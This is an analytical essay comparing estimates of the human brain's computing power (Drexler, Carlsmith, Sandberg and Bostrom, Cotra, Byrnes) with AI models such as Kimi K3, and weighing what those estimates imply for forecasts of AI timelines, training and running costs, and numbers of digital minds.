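Limits on training made this filter strong. By Drexler's account, training the translation system took about 10^21 FLOP, or 12 days on a 1 PFLOP/s machine. Training a system that needed a thousand times as much computation to run would have taken the same machine more than 30 years, even if training computation grew only in proportion. Few laboratories could have attempted that in 2016, so a skill with a true R of 0.1 would almost certainly have gone unmatched.

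Machines have since learned much harder tasks. If Drexler's brain shares are left unchanged, the newer speech and translation models have lower ratios, as this objection predicts. But the newer models also do more than the old ones, so their lower ratios support the objection only weakly.

Drexler replies, without relying on his own choice of shares, that the opposite conclusion requires believing that many substantial tasks each need only "an implausibly small fraction of total neural activity". With the recounted computing requirements, the break-even shares for vision, speech and translation add up to 0.014% of the brain, or 12 million neurons. For the comparison to favour the brain on all three tasks, those neurons would have to be enough to recognise the objects in ten pictures a second, transcribe someone speaking and translate a sentence every second, all at once.

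This is a good answer to the complaint that one person chose the shares, because most people's guesses would be well above the break-even shares. It works less well against someone who doubts the value of C. If matching people at object recognition takes a thousand times EfficientNet-B2's computation, as in Carlsmith's high scenario, the break-even share is 1%, which is plausible. The answer also doesn't help with skills that no machine had matched.

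### Counting the brain's parts

The mechanistic method, which usually assigns some amount of computation to each spike that reaches a synapse, needs neither C nor f. Carlsmith lists such estimates from about 10^12 to 10^17, in various units, and most of the spread comes from their inputs. In 1996 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas got about 10^12 by assuming 10^10 neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing ten times a second, and treating 64 bits as one operation. Two years later the philosopher Nick Bostrom assumed ten times as many neurons, five times as many synapses per neuron and ten times the firing rate. He also assumed five bits per signal and counted each bit as an operation. These differences multiply to a factor of 160,000, although the two methods are nearly identical.

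Errors can also cancel. Adams (2013), in *What is the Computational Capacity of the Brain?*, assumed a billion neurons with 1,000 connections each, firing at 100 Hz, and ten FLOP per spike, which gives 10^15 FLOP/s. His number of neurons is about 86 times too low. His firing rate is at least 100 times too high if Carlsmith is right that neurons average 0.1 to 1 spike a second. Carlsmith's figure rests largely on the energy that spikes use, and one study he cites calculates that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. With 86 billion neurons firing once a second, Adams's method gives 9 × 10^14, almost the same as his original answer. Adams remarked that his estimate was not "impossibly far away" from Moravec's 10^14, but correcting only the number of neurons would have made it more than 80 times higher.

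Carlsmith's own estimate multiplies three ranges:

10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes a second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough to add a synapse's weight to the next cell's voltage. The upper figure of 100 allows for how a synapse's effect rises and fades over time, and for some models of learning. He separately estimates the computation needed to determine whether each neuron fires and gets the same range. He expects other signals, such as those from glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), to add little. He gets the ends of his range by setting every input to its lowest value, then every input to its highest. If the errors were independent and each input's range held with 90% confidence, B would lie between about 6 × 10^13 and 2 × 10^16, though he warns that his low and high choices are not fully independent.

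*Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*, another LessWrong post, narrows Carlsmith's count to between 10^13 and 10^14 spikes through synapses a second. It calls 10^14 FLOP/s a very conservative upper bound for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the range of human abilities. A commenter accepted the count but objected that these operations are very sparse and that graphics chips run neural circuits differently from brains. The objection matters because Carlsmith counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives. A simulation that updated every synapse each millisecond would need at least 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s.

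More detailed simulations cost far more. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, in their 2008 study of whole brain emulation, estimated what it would take to run a working copy of a brain at different levels of detail. Drexler converts three of their levels into ratios for a 1 PFLOP/s machine:

| Level of detail | B (FLOP/s) | R |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10^15 | 1 |
| Individual spiking neurons | 10^18 | 10^-3 |
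| Electrical behaviour within neurons | 10^22 | 10^-7 |

Participants at a workshop on emulation thought the necessary level of detail would probably lie between spiking neurons and the cell's metabolism. According to AI Impacts, they considered 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 the most plausible figures, the last of which is the study's estimate for metabolism. The study's most detailed level, the random behaviour of single molecules, comes to 10^43.

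Kurzweil's own estimates vary widely with the method he uses. Besides the task-based figures of 10^14 and 10^15, his 2005 book includes one that Drexler converts to an R of 0.1, or 10^16, and an upper estimate of 10^19 for simulating a personality. The 10^19 estimate assumes 1,000 calculations for every spike that reaches a synapse.

### Why counting parts gives higher numbers

Carlsmith shows what would happen if someone applied the mechanistic method to a computer chip without knowing how it works. An NVIDIA V100 has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per cycle gives

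2 × 10^10 × 10^9 = 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s

The chip performs about 10^14 FLOP per second, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Multiplying two numbers takes a great many transistors switching in a coordinated way, and most of them do nothing that should count as a separate FLOP.

Emulation has a similar overhead. In an example Carlsmith gives, programmers simulated the 6502 chip transistor by transistor. The original chip ran at about a million cycles a second. The simulation ran at only about a thousand cycles a second on a computer running at about a billion, so it needed roughly a million computer cycles for each cycle of the chip.

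Brains may have the same kind of redundancy, since many neurons seem to carry the same information. Carlsmith cites work suggesting that the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons varies along only about ten dimensions, in which case about ten well-chosen numbers could describe most of that activity. If the redundancy compensates for unreliable cells, a computer would not need to copy it.

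Dividing every mechanistic estimate by 200,000 would still be a mistake, because nobody knows which parts of a brain correspond to transistors, or whether any do. If important computation happens inside synapses or in the chemistry of the cell, counting one FLOP per spike gives too low an estimate.

### One neuron as a deep network

The best evidence for a higher figure comes from attempts to predict a single neuron's behavior. Beniaguev and colleagues, whose 2020 work Carlsmith describes, trained networks to imitate a detailed biophysical model of one neuron from the cortex. Predicting its spikes to the millisecond required a network of seven layers with 128 channels each. That network performs about 10 million multiply-adds per millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s, roughly the compute needed to run EfficientNet-B2 on ten pictures a second. For 10^11 neurons, the total would be 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s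 and R would be 5 × 10^-7.

The table compares this with simpler models of when a neuron fires, all scaled up to 10^11 neurons.

| Model of one neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | B (FLOP/s) | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple cut-off, every 10 milliseconds | 100 | 10^13 | 100 |
| Izhikevich's spiking model | 10^4 | 10^15 | 1 |
| Hodgkin-Huxley equations, one compartment | 10^6 | 10^17 | 0.01 |
| Seven-layer network | 2 × 10^10 | 2 × 10^21 | 5 × 10^-7 |

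One type of receptor accounted for most of the extra computation. When the researchers removed its effects from the biophysical model, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. Because the difficulty has an identifiable biological cause, the result is more convincing evidence that dendrites do something complicated.

This result is much weaker evidence about how much computation a brain needs. The researchers treat their network as an upper bound and think a smaller one may exist. The network also predicts the behaviour of another model under random inputs, and no one knows whether that level of precision matters for anything a person does. Carlsmith points out that it may take a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, even though a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work. To get around this problem, the researchers proposed teaching a real neuron a task such as recognising handwritten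 digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons compute far more than simple models allow.

The shape of dendrites is a reason to expect a smaller figure. Dario Amodei suggested to Carlsmith that because dendrites branch like a tree, a neuron can't have more points at which signals combine in complicated ways than it has inputs. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs, at 1 FLOP per addition and 10 per complicated combination, a model without dendrites needs 1,010 FLOP per step and a model with ten dendritic branches needs 1,120. Even with a branch for every input, the total rises only about elevenfold. However, these figures assume that the models process every input at every step. If synapses need computation only when a spike arrives but dendrites need constant updating, the dendrites could raise the total by a factor of 100 or more.

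### Limits from energy and communication

Physics sets a different kind of limit. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat at body temperature. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, a summary of his survey, calculates that an ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could perform about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s if each FLOP erased a single bit. The figure falls to about 10^21 for 8-bit operations and to about 10^19 for circuits that multiply the way today's do.

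The seven-layer network would need more 8-bit operations than that budget allows. Warm, noisy cells are unlikely to come so close to a physical limit, so the network probably does a lot of unnecessary arithmetic. The principle doesn't strictly rule out a higher requirement, because the brain need not compute with anything like FLOP, and a computation can in theory erase very few bits. But several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were confident that the true requirement is far below the limit.

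Estimates from communication start from how fast signals move around the brain. AI Impacts treats each spike through a synapse as one step along a link in a network, which supercomputer makers also measure. It estimates that the brain performs between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 such steps a second. The supercomputers it examined perform 500 to 600 FLOP for each step, which would put the brain at 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Paul Christiano, another of Carlsmith's advisers, compared the brain with a single V100 chip and found the brain's communication comparable or inferior, which suggests 10^14 FLOP/s or less. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least 100, and Carlsmith has not vetted either.

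### Figures from 2025 and 2026

Newer publications have not narrowed the range. In *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, Ma and Guo (2025) simulated small groups of neurons arranged on a sphere, a layout they chose because it uses little energy. From the repeating patterns in these groups, they predict 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain, or an R of 1.6 × 10^-4. They check the figure against Landauer's principle, find that the brain would be running at up to 79% of the maximum possible efficiency, and take this as support. Such high efficiency seems more like a reason to doubt the estimate, because it is very hard to reconcile with an estimate cited in Carlsmith's survey that synapses and cells use 10^5 to 10^8 times more energy than the thermodynamic minimum.

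In *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, Sharma (2026) uses a figure of 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain, an R of 0.1, to estimate how many brains' worth of computing the world's energy could support. He takes it from a literature that he says ranges from 10^15 to 10^17, and he attributes the spread to differences in what is counted. Counting only spikes that cross synapses gives the low end. Adding the processing of those spikes in dendrites, and then slower chemical signals and glia, raises the estimate. This is a fair account of the disagreement among people who count mechanisms, but it omits the task-based estimates below 10^15.

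### Carlsmith's overall judgement

Carlsmith weighed all four methods and trusts the mechanistic one most. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. By these estimates, a 1 PFLOP/s (10^15 FLOP/s) machine probably at least equals the brain, but there is some chance that it falls short by a factor of more than a million. Drexler's ratio of 10 or more is a stronger claim, because it would require 10^14 FLOP/s to be enough.

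These probabilities are Carlsmith's personal judgements. He is a philosopher by training, and he says that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards lower figures. He also points out that it is generally easier to show that some amount of computation is enough than to show that a brain could not work with less. Among the arguments about his range of 10^13 to 10^17, he finds those for a smaller requirement stronger than those for a larger one. With more time, he would first have investigated whether whole groups of neurons can be summarised in a few numbers.

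## What the ratios can support in forecasts of AI

Forecasters have mostly used estimates of the brain's computing power as a threshold. They argue that if a brain does 10^14 operations a second, machines as able as people become possible once computers reach that speed, and common once such computers are cheap. Others have used the same estimates to predict how fast future AI will run, what its training will cost, and how many minds the world's computers could support.

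### Moravec's date

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec predicted that home computers would perform 10^14 instructions a second before 2030. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of that, but they cost tens of millions of dollars. He saw no reason to use one to imitate a single person when millions of people were available. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000, which he expected in the 2020s.

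Computers reached Moravec's forecast processing speed on time. The RTX 4090, a gaming card on sale in January 2023, performs 8.3 × 10^13 FLOP/s, according to *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI*. Moravec put the computers available to AI programs in 1998 at 500 million instructions a second, so speed had doubled about every 17 months. He also expected computers to keep roughly a megabyte of memory for every million instructions a second, which would be 100 terabytes for a computer that matches a brain, but memory fell far behind, and a gaming card has a few thousand times less than that.

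By Moravec's estimate, computers became powerful enough to match the brain before there was software that could do so. He blamed AI's slow progress between 1960 and 1990 on researchers' computers, which had stayed at about a million instructions a second, and he pointed out that programs improved once the computers did. But in 2017 a laboratory could spend $150,000 and get ten times the computing power he had estimated for the brain, and no program could yet hold a sensible conversation on any subject that came up.

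He also misjudged who would pay for expensive computers, although he had noticed why they would. Animals learn individually, but a robot's learning can be copied, so he expected big computers at the factory to do the training, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of a robot's own computer. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took about 10^23 FLOP, which a computer with 1,000 times the power he estimated for the brain could have done in 12 days. Companies will use very expensive machines for training because the trained model can serve millions of people.

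### Drexler's claim about speed

Drexler's report for the Future of Humanity Institute concludes that "substantially superhuman computational capacity" will accompany broadly capable software, but it does not forecast when such software will exist. If hardware were scarce at that point, the software would run slowly and have less effect. If hardware were already plentiful, which Drexler calls a hardware overhang, the effects could be much greater.

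An R of 10 supports this conclusion only if broad software uses hardware about as well as the narrow programs did. That is doubtful at first, because the first software to do something new is often inefficient. The conclusion also requires that the machine's capacity can be used to run the software faster, not just to serve more users. Researchers can now test both assumptions with language models of known size.

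### A general model at human speed

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that takes text, images and video. Its documentation, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active for each token. The company released the weights on 27 July 2026 (Lv, 2026, *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*). The model finished just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 on many benchmarks, according to *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*.

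At two FLOP per active weight, each token takes about 2.1 × 10^11 FLOP. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimates that people speak conversational English at about 2.5 words a second and read at about 4. At four tokens to every three words, that is about 3.3 tokens a second for speaking and 5.3 for reading. The table adds two models whose active weights DeepSeek has published.

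| Model | Active weights | C, speaking (GFLOP/s) | C, reading (GFLOP/s) | Break-even brain share, speaking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 690 | 1,100 | 0.07% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 330 | 520 | 0.03% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 87 | 140 | 0.009% |

At speaking speed, Kimi K3 therefore needs about 7% of the 10^13 FLOP/s that Drexler's vision case implies for a whole brain, and 0.07% of Carlsmith's 10^15. Turning this into a new estimate for the brain requires a value for f. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, supposes in *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* that about 10% of the cortex does the kind of linguistic and conceptual work that GPT-3 does. If we take a tenth of the brain for Kimi K3,

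B = 6.9 × 10^11 / 0.1 ≈ 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s

and a 1 PFLOP/s machine has an R of about 140. With a share of 1%, R is still 14. For the brain to come out ahead, about 60 million neurons would have to be enough for a well-informed conversation on almost any subject. This is better evidence for Drexler's view than his own tasks were, because the skill is so broad that a tiny brain share is hard to believe.

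But the count is a minimum, because the work per token also grows with the amount of text the model is handling, as Hugging Face's *DeepSeek-V4* explains. At one byte per weight, Kimi K3 would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, so a 1 PFLOP/s machine would be fast enough to run it but would have far too little memory to hold it.

Long reasoning can change the result much more. DeepSeek's V4 models have one mode that answers at once and two that first reason in text. If Kimi K3 wrote 10,000 tokens of reasoning before a 300-word answer, the answer would take 26 times as much computation. A person needs two minutes to say 300 words. Spread over those two minutes, the model's computation raises C to 1.8 × 10^13 FLOP/s and lowers R from 140 to about 5. But if a person would need an hour to work out the answer, the same computation is spread over an hour, and C returns to about 6 × 10^11 FLOP/s.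 Reasoning therefore lowers R greatly on questions that people answer immediately, but has little effect on questions that take them an hour.

The same example shows a limit to Drexler's claim about speed. His forecast has come true for producing text. NVIDIA reports over 150 tokens a second per user for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, about 45 times as fast as a person talks, and Kimi K3 writes 62 a second, about 19 times as fast. But if Kimi K3 generates 10,000 tokens of reasoning, it would take nearly three minutes to give an answer that a person might give in two minutes. NVIDIA's figure is also for a rack of 72 chips, not an affordable laboratory machine.

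None of this shows that 7 × 10^12 FLOP/s would be enough for everything a brain does. Kimi K3 produces only text, while a brain also controls a body, and Moravec expected locomotion and hand-eye coordination to be among the last human skills that machines would match. Its weights also stay fixed during a conversation, whereas a person keeps learning. AI systems are weaker on long projects too. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander wrote that they could do tasks that take people hours and were close to doing tasks that take a day. The strongest systems have since passed the one-day mark on many software tasks, but a job can last for years. If these abilities need much more computation, the ratio for the part of the brain that handles language may not apply to the rest.

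### Paying for training once

Drexler estimates that training took about 10 exaFLOP (10^19 FLOP) for the image and speech systems and 1,000 exaFLOP for translation. A 1 PFLOP/s machine running at full speed would take about three hours and 12 days, respectively. Children take months to years to learn to recognise objects, and longer to learn to translate. He infers that future learning algorithms could master large subjects quickly on similar machines.

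Even so, training takes far more computation than running. At 10^11 FLOP a sentence, the computation that trained the translation system could have translated ten billion sentences, or one a second for over 300 years. Drexler answers that developers train a system once and can divide that computation among any number of copies. With a thousand copies, each one's share equals about four months of translating at the same rate.

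This is a good argument about the cost of using AI, but it helps little in forecasting when a system will arrive. Developers have to finish the whole training run before they can use even one copy. Training GPT-3 would have taken three years on Drexler's machine. He allowed for larger training computers and suggested that developers could train many narrow systems in parallel and combine them. In practice, developers mostly trained single general models on much larger computers.

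Developers may also have to recover the cost quickly, because a newer model can soon overtake theirs. When Kimi K3 appeared, it overtook GLM-5.2, which was only a month old. If future systems have to learn on the job, as employees do, each copy will do some of its learning separately. Developers could perhaps merge what the copies learn, but Drexler's argument covers only learning that happens before the copies are made.

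Another objection is that training time doesn't measure how much data a system needs. Drexler accepts that the networks of 2019 needed enormous amounts and generalised poorly. People can learn from a single example, so he expects software with broad human-level abilities to do the same "almost by definition", which would make its training more efficient. That may be true of the finished software, but he is assuming that someone has already found the better algorithm.

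### Cotra's training estimates

Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built the best-known forecast that uses a brain figure to estimate the computation needed for training. She was forecasting transformative AI, roughly AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She started from about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and multiplied by ten because she judged the network designs of 2020 to be less refined than the brain. The result was 10^16 FLOP for each second of the model's work at human speed. She then used the usual ratio of computation to weights in neural networks to infer that the model would have about 3 × 10^14 weights, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

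The training computation then follows from

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

where F is the FLOP per second of work and P is the number of weights. The last part, K × P^α, is the number of training examples, which grows with the size of the model. H is the horizon, the length of experience the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes about a second, while running a business might take years. Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Depending on its length, her median estimate ranges from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP.

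This formula magnifies an error in the brain figure, because F and P both depend on it. If the number of examples rises in proportion to the number of weights, lowering the brain figure by a factor of 100 lowers the training estimate by a factor of 10,000. Using Drexler's 10^13 instead of 10^15 would therefore shrink the estimated gap between GPT-3 and transformative AI by four orders of magnitude.

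The number of years saved depends on how fast effective compute grows. Effective compute is the computation available for training multiplied by gains in software efficiency. Alexander reports that Cotra expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while the rate is 10.7-fold according to figures from Epoch AI. Growing by four orders of magnitude takes about seven years at the slower rate and about four at the faster one.

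Cotra's main error was in the growth rate. She was nearly right about spending and the price of computing, but she expected software efficiency to improve by about 30% a year, and it improved by about 200%. Going from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP to 10^35 would take 22 years at a steady growth rate of 3.6-fold a year, but 12 years at 10.7-fold. Her original forecast centred on the 2050s, and in 2022 she moved it to 2040. When the analyst John Crox put the newer growth figures into a later version of her model, it gave 2030.

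That supports the method of tracking computation, but it is little evidence for or against the brain figure. Alexander wrote that human-level AI did not yet exist, so nobody knows how much training it takes. Kimi K3 provides a partial check on the computation needed to run such an AI. At reading speed it needs about 1/9,000 of Cotra's 10^16 FLOP/s, and it has 1/100 of the weights she expected. Either transformative AI will need far more computation to run than today's best open models, or her central figure was much too high.

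### Counting digital minds

Some recent writers divide the world's computing power by an estimate of one brain's. Sharma estimates that chips doing AI work in 2024 could perform 1.8 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP/s, which he converts to between 10^5 and 10^7 brains. Dividing by his own range for one brain, 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s, gives a lower end of about 20,000. With Drexler's estimate of 10^13 FLOP/s, the same chips would equal 180 million to 1.1 billion brains. Sharma calls his figures upper limits on capacity and does not claim that so many minds exist.

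In *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, a report for the research group Rethink Priorities, Shiller (2026) asks how many AI systems might soon be candidates for moral consideration. He counts systems with traits such as stable goals, a consistent personality and the ability to learn, and leaves open whether they would be conscious. In his moderate scenario, the world's AI chips can do 6.2 × 10^23 FLOP/s in 2030. In the table, 0.1% of this capacity is assumed to go to digital minds.

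| Computation for one mind | FLOP/s | Minds in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Human brain, Carlsmith's figure | 10^15 | 620,000 |
| Llama-3 405B, 100 tokens a second | 8 × 10^13 | 8 million |
| Human brain, Drexler's vision case | 10^13 | 62 million |
| Llama-2 7B, 100 tokens a second | 1.4 × 10^12 | 440 million |
| Kimi K3 at speaking speed | 7 × 10^11 | 890 million |

Shiller lists Llama-3 405B at 8 × 10^14, but his formula of two FLOP per weight gives the lower value used here. The brain comparison matters less in this application than it seems, because future systems will probably resemble today's models more than brains, as Shiller says. The computation needed to run a model is therefore the more natural unit. He concludes that demand, rather than computing power, will probably limit the number of digital minds. That seems reasonable for uses like companionship, where each person wants only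 a few, but less so for uses like research, which could use almost any amount of computation.

### Do brain figures help with dates?

Several critics of Cotra's forecast reject its comparison with the brain. Alexander reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, distrusted her biological figures and expected some new method to make the calculation irrelevant. Alexander replies that this had not happened as of early 2026 and that progress had been fairly smooth. But *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that the hard part is estimating how much computation human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong. It adds that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who praised her model, replaced the biological figures with his own.

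David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter quoted in *Open Thread 422*, makes a more specific objection. Cotra judged how far machines fall short of brains by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argues that most of those comparisons would have come out much the same 20 years earlier or later. The amount of computation needed depends on how good learning algorithms were in 2020, which the comparisons can't show.

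The spread of the brain estimates is at least as serious a problem. Published figures run from 10^12 to 10^20 FLOP/s, and in Cotra's formula a range of eight orders of magnitude for the brain can become 16 for training compute. That changes the forecast by more than 15 years even at 10.7-fold growth a year, and by 29 years at the rate she expected. Forecasters would need other grounds for narrowing the brain estimate before it could help much in predicting a date.

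### If one gaming PC is enough

Byrnes gives a 75% chance that a single gaming PC with an RTX 4090 could run human-level AI at human speed, once researchers have had about three years to make the software efficient. His standard for human-level AI is the ability to invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. The card's speed is close to the upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s that he draws from Carlsmith's count of spikes. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 108 people gave a median estimate of 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for human-level AI, though Byrnes thinks their question set a lower standard.

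Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's case. He first estimated that an adult brain stores no more than about 10 gigabytes of information, which would fit in the 16 gigabytes he had assumed for the PC. After a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes. That exceeds the PC's memory, but he did not change his probabilities. His greatest worry is that researchers will miss some important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

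In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes goes further and guesses that one gaming card might be enough to train such a system from scratch. He estimates that a person's first 20 years, by the end of which they can be a competent engineer, take only about 20 times as much computation as one year of the engineer's work. He cites an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio in AI. But a card that only just matched a brain would need 20 years to do 20 years of learning. Training on one card is practical only if the brain needs much less than 10^14 FLOP/s, as Byrnes believes, or if the new method learns from much less experience than a person does.

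He doesn't expect language models to get there, however large they become. He expects a different kind of algorithm, closer to the one in the human cortex, and guesses that it is probably 5 to 25 years away. He didn't derive that guess from the brain figure. If a gaming PC already has enough computing power, the date depends on when somebody finds the algorithm, and nobody can predict that by comparing FLOP/s.

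The figure would still matter a great deal for regulation. Governments can find and inspect a few giant data centres, but Byrnes expects that tens of thousands of groups worldwide could train his kind of system once the method was known. Kimi K3 needs so little arithmetic per user that running costs would not stop a similar system from spreading either. However, storing its 2.8 trillion weights takes far more memory than a gaming PC has.
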